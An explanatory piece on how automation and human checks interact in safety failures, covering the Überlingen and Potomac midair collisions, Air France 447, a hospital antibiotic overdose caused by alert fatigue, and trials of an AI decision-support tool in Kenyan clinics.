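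Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes earlier. Controllers had arranged this among themselves for quiet periods, and managers had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller did both jobs as well as the supervisor's. He then had to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport, which neither controller had expected. This required a second radio frequency at a separate workstation, so he had to move between workstations.

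Technicians were also modifying the computer systems that night. They had switched off the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A written notice did not say that the alert would be unavailable and did not mention the telephones. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. Their rules did not allow them to warn the aircraft without first consulting the responsible controller. An audible alert was still working in Zurich and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

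The last 50 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, just as the Tupolev begins descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
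| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent by the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb by the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight remarked that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

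None of the Tupolev crew had practised complete flights with unexpected problems in a simulator, whereas both Boeing pilots had. More such practice might have helped, but the rules contradicted each other. ICAO's technical standards warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, while its operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual treated keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important protection, and TCAS as an additional instrument. European guidance recommended following TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions.

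The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the equipment did not send that information to the ground. If he had never noticed the conflict, the Tupolev crew might well have climbed, and the aircraft might have missed each other. The controller's late correction overrode the TCAS advice because the institutions had not settled which should take priority.

FlightGlobal reported that the BFU concluded the only procedure compatible with TCAS is to follow its resolution advisories. In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

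This rule largely removes the pilot as a check on the computer, so a wrong advisory could do harm. The case for accepting that risk is that pilots have only seconds to act, and two crews using their own judgement may choose the same direction.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots in the cockpit when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path.

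One copilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic within about four and a half minutes of leaving cruising flight, killing everyone on board.

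The French investigation bureau, BEA, attributed the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012; quoted by FlightGlobal). The investigators thought a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made the problem worse.

The crash strongly illustrates Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to take over when the task is hardest. It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the copilots' skills. Neither had trained to fly this aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have acquired the skill they needed. Nobody had compared their manual flying before and after years of using an autopilot, and other crews had recovered after losing their airspeed readings in cruise.

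The warnings may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed became very low, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose could then bring the warning back, which made the correct action seem wrong. The investigators recommended reviewing the stall warning at very low speeds and improving training and instrument displays, according to FLYING.

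Regulators acted before skill loss had been proven. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. That November it issued a rule giving airlines until March 2019 to introduce simulator training in flying manually without reliable airspeed readings and in recovering from full stalls. The rule was a response to both Air France 447 and a fatal stall near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009.

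### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines flight approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so their crews could not hear each other.

The controller had asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33, whose approach path crossed a helicopter route. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the airliner was circling to that runway, but the helicopter's cockpit recording did not contain the word "circling". The airliner was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor said he had the airliner in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the crew would keep clear of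 it by eye, and the controller agreed.

Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. One of the helicopter pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had never positively identified the airliner. Asking him again was a poor check because he could repeat his original mistake.

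The helicopter was at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit. About four minutes earlier, the pilot had said they were at 300 feet and the instructor had said 400. The Army had not made sure that pilots understood how much altimeter error was allowed. Even at the 200-foot limit, a helicopter over the eastern riverbank would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an aeroplane on the normal approach to runway 33.

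In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first blamed the FAA, which had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, not regularly reviewed the route, and not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear by eye, the tower's heavy workload and the Army's failure over altimeters.

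### The warning data

There was plenty of evidence of danger before the collision. From October 2021 to December 2024, commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts do not show whether the pilots were watching each other, so some of the encounters may not have been near misses.

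Crews and controllers had also reported close calls. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots sent their airlines' programmes 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport, but these were among 16,116 reports about the airport. The public ASRS database held 33 reports going back to 1988. In one from April 2024, an airline pilot described a TCAS alert caused by a helicopter about 300 feet below. Controllers had not mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot asked for better separation. The Army's system contained no near-miss reports from the area.

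Some of the data were falsely reassuring. Resolution advisories occurred on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. TCAS does not issue them close to the ground, so an analyst who relied on them would have missed the encounters nearest the runway. Traffic advisories continue at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for later analysis.

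The FAA had received direct warnings as well as the scattered data, in which an analyst might understandably have missed the pattern. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. Confidential reporting can reveal an error, but the people who receive the reports still need the authority and the will to change a route. The FAA removed the relevant section of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

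### Collision warnings near the ground

The airliner's TCAS worked as designed. The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but TCAS gave no instruction to climb because it does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. The pilots did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact.

Designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering false alarms in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limit stayed the same. In NTSB simulations, a newer system, ACAS Xa, would have alerted the crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. If ACAS Xa were also modified to give instructions at lower heights, the simulated risk of collision would fall by more than 90%.

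Equipment that displays the positions broadcast by other aircraft or relayed from the ground could have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter pilots had tablets with an application that could give an alert 48 seconds before the collision. However, Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound.

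ACAS Xa was not available to the crew that night. Its technical standard dates from 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install it until European regulators accepted it, which they did in March 2025. No aircraft was using it in regular service when the NTSB completed its report.

Lower limits could also bring back the unnecessary alerts that the original limits were meant to prevent. Helicopters were already triggering about 111 traffic advisories a month for airline crews near the airport. This creates a risk of alert fatigue, though there is no evidence that this crew dismissed the warning. FAA studies suggest that ACAS Xa would reduce alerts by 65% overall, but that figure is not specific to flights close to a runway. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits first and require them only if they prove safe.

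## A hospital drug overdose that passed every check

Cockpit designers try to limit minor alerts, but hospital software has developed differently. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the American agency for healthcare quality, cites a study in which primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day. In 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. The software had warned the doctor and the pharmacist, but both had dismissed the warning.

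Robert Wachter, UCSF's head of hospital medicine, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. He also discussed the case in the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

### From one tablet to 38½

The boy had come to the hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day to prevent them. Septra combines two drugs, and Intermountain Healthcare's *Sulfamethoxazole and Trimethoprim* lists 160 milligrams (mg) of trimethoprim and 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole in a double-strength tablet. The doctor specified the dose of trimethoprim in the order.

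Doctors often calculate a child's dose from body weight, in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg), so the software accepted doses in either mg or mg/kg. Weight-based dosing is a common source of error. AHRQ PSNet describes an analysis from 2006–2007 in which a wrong dose or quantity accounted for a third of children's medication errors, and 2.5% of those dosing errors caused harm.

The doctor first ordered the drug by weight. The result did not match a whole tablet, so the pharmacist asked her to enter the order again as 160 mg. As Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains, the software defaulted to the unit last used. The doctor typed "160", and the order became 160 mg/kg. The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg:

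- Intended dose: 160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 1 tablet
- Dose ordered: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

Some accounts round this to 39. The doctor typed the same number as the tablet's strength, so the number of tablets matched the boy's weight in kilograms. The order contained the 160 that the pharmacist had asked for, and Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the right number and missed the wrong unit.

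### What each check compared

| Check | What it compared | Why the overdose got through |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert to the doctor | The dose with normal limits | It detected the overdose, but the doctor dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review, with another alert | The order with normal treatment | The pharmacist dismissed the alert and missed the unit |
| Packaging robot | The packages with the order | It supplied exactly what the order specified |
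| Nurse's judgement | The dose with her experience | She had doubts but trusted the earlier approvals and the scan |
| Barcode scan | The drug and patient with the order | Everything matched the wrong order |

The alerts were correct, but they looked much like the trivial ones that staff saw all the time, and alert fatigue caused both the doctor's and the pharmacist's checks to fail. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet. The pharmacist was sharing a cramped room with three others and dealing with alerts about other medicines.

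The order then went to a $7 million robot. In earlier years, a technician would have poured the tablets from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would probably have stopped about halfway to ask what was going on. His guess is plausible but can't be tested. By automating a routine task, the hospital had unintentionally removed a person who might have noticed something odd.

The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and had been at the hospital for ten months. The World (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she considered asking the head nurse, but decided not to. Wachter says she did not want to look foolish and did not feel she had permission to stop the process. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected the barcode scan to show whether the dose was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the machine indicated that she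 needed 38 more.

The boy took this drug every day, so he might have objected. But Salber notes that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the colonoscopy.

The robot and the scanner are like reviewers in the earlier model who always copy the first verdict. They add no protection against a wrong order, though they can prevent a nurse from giving the wrong drug or treating the wrong patient. Even that protection depends on how nurses use the scanner. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a study of 5,793 doses given with barcode scanning, in which observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases.

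The boy swallowed all the tablets. He later felt anxious, slightly confused and numb all over, and then had a major seizure. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired nobody and discussed the case openly, in line with Reason's system approach.

Wachter has since raised a similar concern about AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop, and the one patients sue, when a system that was right the last 20 times goes wrong.

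### The arithmetic of alert fatigue

Most alerts are false alarms because serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drug orders are seriously wrong, and the software gives an alert for 9 of them. It also gives an alert for 198 of the 990 sound orders, or one in five. The share of alerts that matter is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 198) ≈ 4%

A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right about 96% of the time. If only one order in 1,000 were seriously wrong, fewer than one alert in 200 would flag a serious error, even though the software would be just as good at distinguishing wrong orders from sound ones.

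A system that detects fewer errors can therefore prevent more of them. If doctors read only a third of the 207 alerts, and the important ones look like the rest, they will stop about 3 of the 10 errors. Suppose a narrower system detects 7 errors and raises 10 false alarms. Doctors who read all 17 alerts would stop all 7 errors.

### How often doctors override alerts

KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* quotes an older estimate that clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of safety notifications. Most newer figures are also high. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about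 possible drug interactions.

Override rates can be lower. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, examined 46,212 medication alerts and found that doctors overrode 22% in the emergency department, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics.

An override rate alone cannot show whether doctors are being careless. In the example above, a perfect doctor would override 198 of the 207 alerts. Doctors can also override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason they gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and the second most common was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%), though some may have picked whichever reason let them continue.

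Judging whether an override was appropriate requires checking the patient's records. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for American hospital patients in 2018 and judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The other 40% included overrides of warnings that should have changed the order. Another review, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, linked overridden alerts on antibiotic prescriptions to dosing errors, including overdoses, many of which reached patients and caused symptoms.

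### Does electronic ordering make care safer?

Early studies of electronic ordering were encouraging. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, combined results from hospital studies and found about half as many medication errors with electronic orders as with paper ones.

Two studies from 2005 had already given reasons for caution. Ross Koppel and colleagues identified 22 ways one hospital's ordering system could contribute to errors, for instance by scattering a patient's medicines over many screens. Yong Han and colleagues found that deaths among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced electronic ordering. The hospital changed other procedures at the same time, and staff could not enter orders until a child had arrived. The rise may therefore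 reflect how the hospital introduced the system rather than electronic ordering in general. Both studies concern software from two decades ago.

Recent reviews report smaller and less certain benefits than the early studies did. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, collected 69 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but the proportion was higher in before-and-after studies (50 of 56) than in randomised trials (8 of 13). Some of the improvement in before-and-after studies may have happened without the alerts, and most of these studies had not allowed for seasonal changes. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

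*Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) considered only randomised trials and found 15% fewer medication errors with electronic systems. That figure excludes three of the 12 trials, whose results differed greatly from the other nine. In a new setting, the estimated effect ranged from a 34% reduction in errors to a 9% increase. The trials measured quite different outcomes, from insulin control to dispensing errors. Decision-support systems as a group reduced errors by 20%, but the one remaining trial of alerts alone showed no clear effect. The effect on harm from drugs was also uncertain.

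*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) gives a more favourable figure, citing reviews in which medication automation cut serious errors by 30–50%. But the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority examined 811 serious prescribing errors reported between 2004 and 2016 and judged that electronic ordering with decision support would probably have caught only 21.5% of them.

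In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls illegible paper prescriptions and charts that only one person could read at a time. The trials support his view on medication errors, but they don't establish how much harm the software prevents.

### Hard limits on doses

A hard limit blocks an order instead of asking the doctor to confirm it. If the UCSF software had blocked any single dose above ten tablets of Septra, it would have stopped this order and would hardly ever have obstructed a legitimate one. However, a limit that high would not have caught a threefold overdose.

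*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders, which made up 42% of all alerts, stopped 1%. The levels also covered different problems, so the figures do not isolate the effect of making an alert mandatory.

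Intravenous pumps can also have hard limits. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a study in which smart pumps with dose limits monitored 124,229 infusions and prevented 36,942 departures from the safe range, many of which might have been harmless.

Blocking an order can be dangerous when a patient needs it. One trial reviewed by Bell and colleagues tested an almost absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic combination sold as Septra. The researchers ended the trial early after some patients got the antibiotic late and others stopped warfarin by mistake. Hard limits are better suited to doses that no doctor would choose than to combinations that are risky but sometimes necessary.

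### Fewer alerts and better defaults

AHRQ PSNet recommends removing unimportant alerts, using test results to target the rest, and interrupting doctors only for severe risks. Colours can also show how serious an alert is, as in an AI system used in Kenyan clinics. A Veterans Affairs programme based on such principles, which also trained doctors to manage their alerts, reduced alerts by a small but meaningful amount. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) also recommends tailoring alerts to the clinician's role. Software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if no alert appears and a patient is harmed.

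Even a narrowly targeted alert can be a nuisance to some doctors. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down the drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, including 60% of those for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4% of the rest. Limiting the alerts to patients who had not taken these painkillers before would have removed 845 of the 882 overrides, but also 567 alerts that doctors accepted.

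Changing the order form may prevent errors without alerts. AHRQ PSNet attributes much of electronic ordering's success to standard doses and the end of handwriting and copying errors, and describes alerts as only modestly effective. For Septra, the form could offer "one tablet" as the usual choice, or show the number of tablets before the doctor signs. But defaults need care, because a unit carried over from the previous order caused the UCSF error. *The Impact of Digital Hospitals on Patient and Clinician Experience* lists auto-filled fields among the new sources of error in digital hospitals. Wachter contrasts medical software with the Boeing 777 cockpit, which pilots tested for thousands of hours while engineers sat behind them and watched.

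### Machine-learning filters

A machine-learning filter uses records of past alerts to estimate how likely a doctor is to override a new one, and hides it if an override is almost certain. In the earlier example, a filter that hid 90% of the false alarms and one of the nine useful alerts would leave about 28 alerts, 8 of them useful. The share of useful alerts would rise from 4% to 29%.

Such a filter can also reproduce doctors' mistakes. The doctor and pharmacist at UCSF both dismissed a correct alert, so a filter trained on their responses would classify it as useless. It is safer to train the filter on evidence about the patient or on experts' judgements of past alerts. For example, an allergy alert is probably false if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. The investigators who reviewed overridden antibiotic alerts used their findings to eliminate some of the useless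 ones.

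## An AI second check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a decision-support system called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. The system can comment on almost any part of a visit but interrupts only for serious concerns. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, so an officer with a difficult case often has no senior colleague to ask.

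### The version officers had to ask for

From 2019, Penda's record system used fixed rules to give reminders for some common conditions. Adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The rules covered only a narrow range of illnesses. In February 2024, Penda added a language model that officers could consult by pressing a button, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

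Officers used this version in only about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months, so the 60% may describe a later period. Some officers skipped the button when a case looked familiar or they felt confident, though an officer who is making a mistake may also feel confident. Slow internet and suggestions of medicines unavailable in Kenya put others off.

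Officers often did nothing with the advice they asked for. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 and found that officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The reviewers considered 7.8% of the model's responses potentially harmful. By their count, officers followed 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, which suggests that officers in the same clinics relied on the model both too little and too much.

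That comparison is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

### How the new version decides when to interrupt

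The version Penda introduced in January 2025 doesn't wait for a request. When an officer finishes typing in a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The accompanying instructions summarise relevant guidelines and give examples of each level of concern. The model returns one of three colours with a reason and a suggested action:

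- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can acknowledge a red alert and leave the decision unchanged, so the alert is not a hard limit. If the officer changes something, the model checks the record again.

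NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

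Penda's staff had to experiment with the timing. They considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. In another early design, acknowledging a red alert ran the model again, which could trap an officer in a cycle of pop-ups. Staff added the green tick because officers were pausing in case an alert was coming. Responses slowed when many officers used the system at once, and engineers had to bring the average response time back below three seconds.

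The alert thresholds were also a problem. The model initially gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that officers at a busy clinic could not always fill. Penda relaxed that standard to avoid alert fatigue but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because later decisions depend on them.

AI Consult is only partly independent of the officer because it relies on the officer's notes. It could flag the boy's heart rate because someone had recorded it. If an officer never asks about a symptom, AI Consult may reach the same wrong diagnosis from the same incomplete record.

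### The 2025 study of errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to half the officers at each clinic, chosen by a method equivalent to random allocation. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it.

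The raters counted errors broadly. The published figures imply that they found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 57%. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Because the raters were blinded, this disagreement is more likely to have made a difference between the groups look smaller than to have created one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. An officer could have received a better rating just for recording more of an equally good examination.

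OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Although the allocation was effectively random, this was not a randomised trial of patient outcomes. In Penda's routine telephone calls eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had not responded.

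Patients' later behaviour can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

### Coaching and learning

In the first month, officers with the tool made 17% fewer errors in taking histories and 14% fewer in ordering tests. Diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both reductions may have been due to chance. The software also checked the other group's records without showing those officers the results, so Penda could see that officers with the tool were leaving serious concerns unresolved almost as often as officers who never saw the alerts.

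Penda then began coaching the officers and telling them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at about 40%. The software and the coaching together therefore produced the reduction in errors.

Among officers with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. This suggests that officers learned to avoid common errors before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. The study did not include a period after the tool was removed, so its results don't show whether officers would have worked better without it.

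Visits that ended green were less likely to contain errors than those that ended red, but errors were still common. Raters found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits that ended green for diagnosis and 46.2% of those that ended red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. An officer who stopped looking for problems after a green tick would have missed many of the errors the raters found.

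Penda's safety reports covered two deaths that might have been prevented if officers had heeded the model's alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose officer had the tool. The infant's case was in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen them.

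### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to measure AI Consult's effect on patients, reported in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

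The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The trial did not establish a benefit, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

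The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if the tool was used more at clinics where treatment fails more often. The numbers in this table are invented to show how:

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

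The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients treated with it were at the higher-risk clinic. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

The groups in the real trial were similarly uneven. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, the number of patients in each group at a clinic depended on who worked there and how busy they were. Allowing for differences between officers also keeps a few officers with many failures from dominating the result.

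The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates for individual clinics towards the overall average.

### Better notes, but little change in several treatments

Reviewers also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. For example, if 60% of treatment plans were appropriate without the tool, about 72% would be appropriate with it. The notes were also more comprehensive with the tool. The University of Birmingham put this kind of result in a headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

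But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and running the model cost 4 cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

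### Red alerts that officers only partly followed

An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and what officers did about them:

| Panel's finding | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
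| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Officer's response not clinically justified | 71.6% |

Most of the 716 unjustified responses were not outright refusals. Officers ignored the advice or followed it fully in only 427 cases. Even if the panel had objected to all of these, at least 289 of the unjustified responses must have come from officers who followed the advice partly. An officer might, for instance, add a missing detail to the notes but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

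These figures suggest considerable under-reliance, but they don't prove that officers were wrong in seven cases out of ten. The panel worked from written records, which may not mention that a medicine was out of stock or that the patient refused a test. Officers in the earlier study also complained that the model flagged injections even when they had recorded that the patient could not keep tablets down. In the NPR report, Njeri says the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong otherwise. She and her colleagues may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to act on advice that is correct but not very useful.

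Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for officers to use the tool. Coaching might have increased its effect. But pressure to obey every red alert would make officers more likely to follow the 4% that were unsafe or inappropriate. In experiments, errors planted in a computer's advice have misled physicians.

### How large a decisive trial would have to be

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a system that only gives advice. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2% to about 1.5%. Using the standard formula and the trial's planning assumptions, the researchers would have needed roughly 45,000 patients to detect that reliably, nearly five times as many as they enrolled.

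Deaths and hospital admissions are a more objective measure, but they are even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. Simulations reported by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

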